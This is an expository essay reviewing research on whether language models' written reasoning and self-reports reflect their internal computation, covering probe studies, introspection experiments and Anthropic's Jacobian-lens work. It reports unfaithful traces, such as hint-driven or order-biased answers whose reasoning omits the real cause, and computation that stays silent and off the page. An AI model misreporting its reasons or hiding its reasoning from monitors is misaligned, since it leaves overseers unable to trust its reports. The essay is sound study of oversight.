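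With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write, so a high probability of success at the start may only mean that the model reliably works out the answer in that reasoning.

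They also applied their measure to a hint test. The smallest model judged 100 accounts in which most readers had blamed the author, with and without a cue in the prompt suggesting that the author was not to blame. The model judged the author not to blame in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its traces without the cue and 15% with it. In the other 85%, no step shifted the answer much, not even one that mentioned the cue. Written reasoning that mentions a hint may therefore still have had little effect on the answer.

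### Traces that continue after the answer is fixed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how early a model settles on its final answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They interrupted each reasoning trace at many points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained probes, small programs that predict the final answer from the model's activations. For comparison, another language model read the trace so far and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

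On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mainly requires recall, the forced answers and the probes accurately predicted the final answer from the start. The reader needed much more of the trace to do the same. When one question asked what people meant by "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before the trace began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times.

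On the hardest part of GPQA, all three methods began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1 they then improved together, as they should if the model works out its answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved over the trace. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes detectable in the text about as fast as in the activations. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the recall test and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the two rates were far from matching.

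Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when it continues as if the model were still deciding. A check that doesn't change the answer may still be real, even though "performative" suggests pretence. Someone who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total. To find out whether a model's checks work, researchers need cases in which the early answer is wrong.

In one of their examples, later reasoning overturned an answer that had looked settled. DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

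Remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are a modest sign that the answer is still open. They made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. One such remark therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.25 in favour of real uncertainty. The remarks also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. They tended to follow a change in some tests and precede it in others, depending on how the researchers defined a change.

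Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer becomes fixed. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and recorded its confidence in the answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most. For GPT-OSS 20B on a standard set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%.

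To compare the text on either side of the boundary, the researchers took GPT-OSS 20B's traces for hard competition problems and shifted some of the numbers by up to 5:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though the comparison is not quite even. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model fewer correct numbers to recover from. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so errors in the later text can affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it might help the model calibrate its confidence or answer a follow-up question.

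The text before the boundary often contains tentative answers that the model later drops. When GPT-OSS 20B solved the same problem several times, any two of its traces typically shared most of these answers. This overlap would be surprising if the tentative answers played no part in the model's reasoning.

In these tests, where the boundary fell depended more on the model family than on task difficulty. That seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' contrast between recall and science questions, but the two groups selected their traces differently. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case that the model could answer correctly without a trace. This would exclude many of the easy recall questions on which the text lagged furthest behind.

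### How far the task decides

The more a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the stronger the case for trusting that reasoning. According to Du and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning traces tend to be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without them. Du and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this finding. Almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained a consequential step, while responses to easier problems more often had none.

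*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that even a model that relies on its written reasoning may also use information from elsewhere and leave part of the computation unwritten. According to *Opening the Black Box*, models also sometimes correct a written mistake without changing the text, so a reader who follows the steps would find an error that did not affect the result.

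The order of the sentences in a reasoning trace may matter less than a reader would assume. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that when models were given finished traces with the sentences shuffled, their accuracy stayed close to what it was with the intact traces, across eight model set-ups and three datasets. Shuffling the individual words reduced accuracy substantially. A model that answers from a finished trace apparently relies more on what the sentences contain than on how they follow from one another. The order may still have been essential while the model was writing the trace.

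Questions of pure recall are at the other extreme. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a test question about which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a term that a person who had never met it could not derive. A trace that appears to derive it is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached the answer.

The evidence is less clear for questions of judgement and common sense. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that reasoning traces often bring only limited gains on such tasks. But models that learned to reason from another model's outputs relied heavily on their traces and frequently changed their initial answers. When other reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake. Even traces that failed the tests of faithfulness sometimes affected the model's confidence.

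*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning traces from leading models in response to ordinary prompts, with no planted hint. In one case, a model applied different standards depending on which of two locations the question named first, and never mentioned the order. Such a case is closer to what an archive contains than one with a professor's guess planted in the prompt. A reader can notice this kind of bias only by comparing answers to both versions of the question.

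Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. On the recall test, probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start of the trace. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A large model can therefore recall an answer that a small one has to work out. As models improve, a trace on a given question may become weaker evidence of how they reached the answer, even if it reads better.

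An essay is harder to test than any of these because it usually has no single answer that a researcher can force the model to give at each sentence. Scalena and colleagues note that a commitment boundary may not exist for such work. If an essay comes with its trace, a researcher who can run the model could pick one conclusion, such as the essay's verdict on a policy, and resample from successive points to see when it becomes likely. Even if the verdict appeared in nearly every continuation from the first line, that would not prove that the written arguments had no effect on it. The researcher would still have to alter the arguments and see whether the verdict changed.

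## What a model's statements about itself can show

Some sentences in an archive describe how the model arrived at the others. Suppose an essay by Claude Opus 3 argues for a tax on land and then adds, "I considered two options before choosing this one." A reader can check whether the argument's conclusion follows without knowing anything about the author. She can't check the added sentence in the same way. It is testimony, so she should believe it only if she has reason to think that whatever produced it had access to the process it describes.

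A reader usually has reason to trust a human witness, because the witness was in a position to observe what he describes. Someone who says that a car was red, for example, was standing on the corner when it went by. Nobody knows in advance whether a language model is in a similar position to observe its own computation. The model has also learned from countless people who wrote that they had weighed two options, so it could write the same about itself by imitation, whether or not it had weighed them.

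### When people misreport their reasons

People also describe processes that they did not observe. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked directly.

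Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain their choices with everyday theories about why anyone would make such a choice, and are right when the theory happens to be right. Observers who knew only the situation often gave the same explanations as the participants.

Critics found this too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a participant sees only her own choice, while the experimenter discovers the effect by comparing many people's choices. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings experiment. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. A shopper who said she had chosen for quality would then have described her rule correctly, and position would have mattered only because it set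 the order of comparison. People can also report what they are currently attending to, as Ericsson and Simon argued. So human self-reports are reliable about some things and not others, and a speaker's confidence is a poor guide to which. Researchers have to find out whether language models report anything about themselves reliably.

### An interview about inner speech

In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, the philosophers Mann and Gregory (2024) describe a conversation with an OpenAI model from 2022. They wanted to know whether the model silently talks to itself. They thought this extremely unlikely, so any good evidence for it would have been interesting.

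Mann and Gregory first asked the model whether it had inner speech. It replied that it did, and that it often rehearsed what it was going to say. They call these replies testimony, and they then gave the model tasks that a person would probably do by talking silently. In one, they told it to give only the last word of the answer it would otherwise give. For the first man on the moon it wrote "Armstrong", which a person might reach by first saying "Neil" to herself. For the second line of "Jingle Bells" it wrote "Bells" instead of "sleigh". It also wrote that "shorten" does not rhyme with the invented word "lorten" because the vowel sounds differ, and then gave the same vowel for both.

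Before turning to rhymes, the researchers asked the model whether other words went through its mind during the last-word tasks. It answered, "I considered multiple words and phrases before settling on the most appropriate answer."

A model that had considered several words might write this, but so might a model that was continuing the conversation as a person would, especially after a leading question. In another reply, the model wrote that it had worked out an "accurate response" to each question, although some of its responses were plainly wrong. The tasks also provided little evidence, because "Armstrong" is the obvious word to associate with the moon landing, with or without a silent "Neil". Mann and Gregory point out that even the wrong answer "Bells" could have followed a silent "Jingle", so the answers can hardly test the hypothesis when both right and wrong ones fit it.

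Mann and Gregory conclude that people should be very reluctant to attribute inner speech to what is basically an advanced autocomplete system. Their reasoning comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A better reason for doubt is that the researchers could not check the answers against the model's internals, because OpenAI had not released the model.

### Conditions for believing a self-report

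*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, and models' accounts of how they add two numbers, for example, often are not. The description must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. An accurate description can fail this condition, as when a model says it is a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to. Finally, the state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model rereads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it, any reader of those replies could have concluded the same.

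Lindsey adds that the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model's activations towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may write "I am thinking about" because the question calls for it, and then "love" because of the push, without having recognised anything. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence about this condition.

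Researchers disagree about whether a model's self-report must add to what outsiders can find out in order to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition that requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this is too easy to meet. They require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

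Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model can sometimes estimate its own temperature correctly from text that the temperature helped to cause. But anyone can see that text is wilder at high temperatures. Song and colleagues found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that a different model, given the same prompt and text, can infer the setting just as well.

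The stricter definition suits a reader of an archive because she already has the text. A self-report that only repeats what she could infer from the text gives her no new evidence.

Experimenters testing whether a model can monitor itself can easily overlook what an outsider could infer from the text alone. Li Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They showed the model examples and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers with access only to the words, and these did as well or better. When the labels had no connection with the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

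### Whether a model can predict itself best

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing the continuation first.

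"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On kinds of prompt absent from this training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability cannot explain the advantage. More training examples did not remove it either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

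This is good evidence that a model can have information about itself that another model does not pick up from examples. But the advantage appeared only after special training and for short replies. The trained models did no better than a simple guess when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Llama also had no advantage in predicting when a user's hints or doubts would change its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, making the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. If a model writes that the user's opinion did not influence it, these results give no reason to trust the model over an outsider.

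Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs the start of its reply internally and then reads off the second character. That would let it predict what it would do, which is different from identifying what it is doing or has just done. Lindsey also reports a competing explanation from a paper by Siyuan Song and colleagues, which found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Every model resembles itself most, so it should have some advantage in predicting itself even without introspection.

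### Planting a concept

To test reports about a current state, an experimenter needs to know what that state is. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this problem by creating the state himself, in experiments that he first published in October 2025. He recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers v that roughly represents bread. He then added it to the model's activations h in one layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt:

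h′ = h + α × v

Here α sets the injection strength. Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the concept first, it might have inferred the injection from its own words.

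Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Planting concepts also did not make it more likely to wrongly answer yes to unrelated questions.

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate is probably below 3%, so a successful report is at least six or seven times as likely with a planted concept as without one. The absence of such a report is much weaker evidence that no concept was planted. If researchers plant a concept in half of the trials, a trial without a successful report lowers the probability that they planted one from 50% to only about 44%. In one clear failure, after Lindsey planted "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

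Even a successful report may include made-up details. Opus 4.1 sometimes described a planted concept as too intense or claimed an emotional reaction to it, and the experiment could not check those claims.

Another experiment resembles the one with the stockings. Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. But if he had also added a representation of "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant to, and it made up a reason. Its answer about intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state. The interview about inner speech could not establish such a link.

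### Replications and objections

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two very large models that have public weights and 821 concepts. They counted only coherent replies. The table gives each model's highest rate at any layer, averaged over several strengths:

| Model | Claimed to detect a planted thought | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
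|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had planted. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept mainly because the planted activations make them more likely to mention it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up an explanation afterwards.

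The answers to the control questions call for some caution. At one of the more convincing settings, Qwen with a planted concept also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected a planted thought, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result.

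Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found a moderate rate of detecting planted concepts, with no false alarms, under their main prompts. Detecting a concept and naming it used largely separate mechanisms. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent confirmation. Google's Gemma 3 27B could not do the task before it was trained as an assistant. It claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials with a planted concept and 42% of trials without one, so its claims did not help distinguish the two.

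Singh and colleagues question whether the successful reports in Lindsey's trials were about changed activations or just about something unusual, since both were present in the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they failed to tell prompt manipulation from changed activations.

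This shows that the reports are not specific to changes in the activations, though they may still be related to the model's internal state. A person who hears ringing may be unable to tell whether it comes from a distant alarm or her own ears, but she can still report the ringing. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also argue that even perfect detection would not prove monitoring, since a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the model became too large.

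Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered part of the computation in eight smaller models (0.5 to 15 billion weights), or only pretended to, and asked them whether anything had changed. In his main set of 11,216 paired trials, the models' answers distinguished real changes from pretended ones no better than guessing. Yet in the two models he examined most closely, a simple probe of the activations could tell whether he had intervened 75% and 96% of the time, so the information was inside those models but did not reach their answers. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence in it when he had intervened. Ferrara leaves open whether larger models would do better, so his result does not contradict the findings on Claude and the largest open models.

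### Reading an unchecked self-report

The experiments planted single concepts or asked about very short replies. None tested whether a model can report how it chose between two arguments for a tax. The success with planted words is therefore little evidence about whether that sentence in the essay is accurate, and the failures with stories and film reviews suggest that longer texts are harder. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still called it a matter of debate whether models have privileged access at all.

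Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes that it considered two options 80% of the time when its activations did represent two, and 75% of the time when they did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.07, so a reader who thought it 50% likely that the activations represented two options should raise that to 52% after reading the statement. The statement that Opus 3 was at peace with its retirement is similarly weak evidence, as are LaMDA's descriptions of its inner experience. Denials are no better as evidence, because a model's statement that it has no inner states to report may reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better.

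An investigator can use an unchecked self-report to decide what to look for. If a model reports that it considered two options while writing an essay, and the essay comes with a reasoning trace, she can check whether both options appear in the trace. If they do, the trace is her evidence and the model's later statement adds almost nothing. If they do not, someone with the weights could look for a second option in the activations. Developers who have kept the model could also test it with prompts like the one behind the essay, on many choices where they control the number of options. If its reports matched the number of options more closely than another model's guesses from the same text, its statement about the essay would deserve some of the trust given to those reports.

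## What measurements inside the model add to the text

To look for a second option in a model's activations, a researcher has to find out what the activations represent. A large model computes thousands of unlabeled numbers for every token in every layer. The researcher can train a probe to predict some property of the text from these numbers, or change the numbers and see how the output changes.

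### Reading activations and changing them

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) explain how researchers train a probe for truth. A researcher gives a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations in one layer, and labels each set of activations true or false. She trains the probe on the activations and labels, without the sentences, and tests it on new cases. If the probe does well, the activations contain information that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

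One group of researchers trained a model to predict the next move in the board game Othello, giving it only sequences of moves. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, although it had never had direct access to the board.

A probe can detect something other than what the researcher intended. Some probes for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so they were not detecting truth in general. Even a probe that detects the right property does not show that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern that the model does not use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Ferrara's probes, for example, detected changes inside two models that did not appear in the models' answers.

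To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change that pattern. If they replace a pattern that seems to stand for one thing with a pattern for another, and the output changes to match, the model was using the pattern. The test that altered the written carry in 8,493 × 7 follows the same logic, but here researchers change the model's activations instead of the text. A large enough change to the activations can also alter the output just by disrupting the model, so researchers need to compare it with other changes of the same size.

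### Tests made for children and crows

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They drew on psychological research to design their tasks and judged the model by its output. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski, who co-wrote the work on copying discussed earlier, thinks this method cannot settle the question. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024), he asks why such tests work on children and animals.

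When a child passes a false-belief test, psychologists conclude that she reasoned much as an adult would. They already know from evolutionary biology and studies of the brain that her brain resembles an adult's in relevant ways. The same kind of knowledge supports the conclusion that a crow is behaving intelligently when it bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. Given that knowledge, it seems far-fetched that the child or the crow is only a sophisticated mimic. A language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing and runs on silicon, so mimicry is not far-fetched in its case. Grzankowski thinks a test that is good enough for a child may not be good enough for a model, though he doesn't think silicon rules out intelligence.

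His second objection, that a mimic need not be intelligent, is a version of Block's psychologism. He still believes that language models show real sparks of intelligence, because of the activity inside them as well as what they write.

Grzankowski's comparison with crows supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Biologists cannot trace the steps by which a crow decided to bend the straw, but they know that crow brains resemble human brains in some respects, which makes mimicry an unlikely explanation. For a language model, something else could make mimicry unlikely, such as newly invented premises that no training text covers. His case for looking inside the model is stronger when two different processes would give the same answers to almost anything a tester might ask.

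### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025 Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One roughly estimated the total, and the other found only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. Combining the two results gives the answer. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for instance, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

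When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer 95 fits both methods. Even a wrong answer might not show which one the model used, because 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from an estimate that was ten too low. From the exchange alone, a reader could tell that the model had calculated something, but not how.

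The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache compare this mismatch with the limits of human introspection, which they consider largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is a commentary on a more ambitious attempt to find out which of its internal states a model can put into words.

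### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic made that attempt in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model keeps a list of numbers, h, for each token, and every layer updates it. After the last layer, a fixed table, W_U, turns h into a score for every possible next token. In the middle layers, h is not yet in a form that W_U can decode reliably, so the Jacobian lens translates it first.

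To build the lens, the researchers work out how a tiny change to the list at layer ℓ and position t would change the final list at that position and at each later one, t′. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

E stands for the average. To read a particular set of activations, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own last steps:

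lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations would, in an average context, make the model more likely to write, now or later. A pattern may promote a word in one prompt for a reason specific to that prompt, so averaging brings the measurement closer to a general readiness to use the word.

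The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Real activations lie only partly in the J-space, and that part never accounted for more than 10% of their variation in the researchers' measurements.

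In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply," and it output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", and also "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, it showed the next word of the output. The word "halfway" suggests that the model was keeping track of its progress, but this observation alone doesn't show whether the model used that information.

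### Swapping a silent thought

Gurnee and colleagues then replaced one word's direction with another's and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

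The researchers compared swapping the unstated step ("spider") with swapping the answer ("8") directly. Swapping the step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the step before it had the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", and swapping the step just inserted the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

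The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They found a pattern for each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part explained only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the relevant part of the J-space was held fixed. The outside part therefore seems to have worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

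The swaps often failed too. In another test, the researchers applied each swap, such as "France" for "China", to several questions, such as those about the capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers largely outside the J-space, or the lens does not capture how it represents them. The first explanation would fit the addition example, where the model's description did not match its calculation.

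A test with the length of lines shows the same information in use both with and without the J-space. A model that continues a text in lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with one of three tasks, then changed every number in the forties within the J-space to the corresponding number in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Result before the swap | Result after the swap |
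|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Eleven such passages gave the same overall pattern. Likewise, when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model as it processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

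### Suppressing the J-space

Besides swapping one word for another, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply stop the model from writing its answer.

The model still wrote fluently. Even when the researchers did this across the widest range of layers, it classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with one unstated step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It also did much worse at summaries, analogies and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without any interference.

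The most relevant result for readers of reasoning traces is that, on school mathematics problems, suppressing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. This independently supports the view that such steps can be part of the calculation.

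Suppressing part of the J-space also changed how Sonnet 4.5 wrote about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, the model normally used the language of thinking and feeling. Under suppression, it still wrote coherently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical way. Its writing changed in the same way when it described an imaginary person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. Moving language about a model's inner life therefore seems to depend on machinery that also produces such language for invented characters, so this language is poor evidence of anything special to the model.

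### What reaches the page

Some reasoning never appears in the text. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 wrote only 49, but the lens showed 21 as the top-ranked value, then 42 and then 49 in later layers. An archive containing only the answer would not record the intermediate results, and a reader could not infer from the answer's shortness that the model did little to reach it.

Gurnee and colleagues' more surprising claim is that a model uses much the same patterns to reason silently as it does to report. When they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, swapping the J-space part of the pattern for another item's brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the pattern. The same part of the pattern thus mattered for both the report and the unstated steps. In another experiment, they trained a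 model to state ethical principles if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task. It then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks, and removing the related words from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

The swap experiments bear on Levy and colleagues' suggestion that the words in a trace might be a private code. In the successful swaps, "ant" led to six legs and "French" to Victor Hugo, so inside the model these words had effects that fit their ordinary meanings. But the lens can show only what it can match to a single token, so it might miss steps that have no such word, perhaps including the rough estimate in 36 + 59. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some silent steps correspond to words, but weak evidence about how many do. They also show only that a model could often have written down the steps it uses,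 not that it will.

### Commentaries and a partial replication

Anthropic's researchers designed these experiments and ran them on the company's own models. Outsiders cannot repeat them on Claude, but the company released code for the lens and invited comments from experts who had seen a draft.

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that all of these systems can access. They call the discovery of something similar in a language model a landmark, but they also list differences. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the J-space can have about 25 active directions, although later analyses suggested these amount to only about six distinct ideas. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of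 activity, whereas a language model's only comparable loop runs through the text it writes.

The other comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that the study found a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They are not yet convinced that these form a single stream, in which earlier contents shape later ones through shared mechanisms. For example, the representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might work independently. They add that the lens selects patterns for their influence on future output, which could partly explain why those patterns are so influential. The distinction between a set and a stream matters for an essay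 because a reader who follows its argument from beginning to end naturally imagines one connected train of thought behind it, and a set of accessible representations would not establish that there was one.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a kind of working memory overwhelming. He and two junior researchers also built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using 25 prompts. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the details of his replication are mixed:

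- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction.
- Telling the model to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- The tests with several languages worked, both for reading the J-space and for changing it.
- On questions with an unstated step, swapping the step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. This leaves open the sceptic's explanation that the study on Claude had tried to rule out.
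- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda suggests that the failures may reflect his team's errors or the limits of a weaker model, and that the questions with an unstated step may have been too easy. These explanations are reasonable but unconfirmed. The replication supports the claim that some models represent words internally without writing them. It gives much less support to the claim that silent, multi-step reasoning runs through the J-space, and for now the evidence for that claim comes mainly from Anthropic. Nanda also finds the training with ethical reflections interesting, but he thinks it is weak evidence about the J-space in particular because other theories of how models work could have predicted the same outcome.

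### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede take the opposite view from Grzankowski, arguing that measurements inside a model cannot reveal its mental states unless researchers first study its behaviour in many settings.

Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. Philosophers have proposed that an internal state of a model counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits with the model's other such states, occurs across different subjects and guides what the model does. Friedman and Duede reply that acceptance, a different state, could pass much the same tests. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent. She draws conclusions from his innocence, keeps her statements consistent with it and plans her questions around it, but outside court she might not bet even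 a small sum on it.

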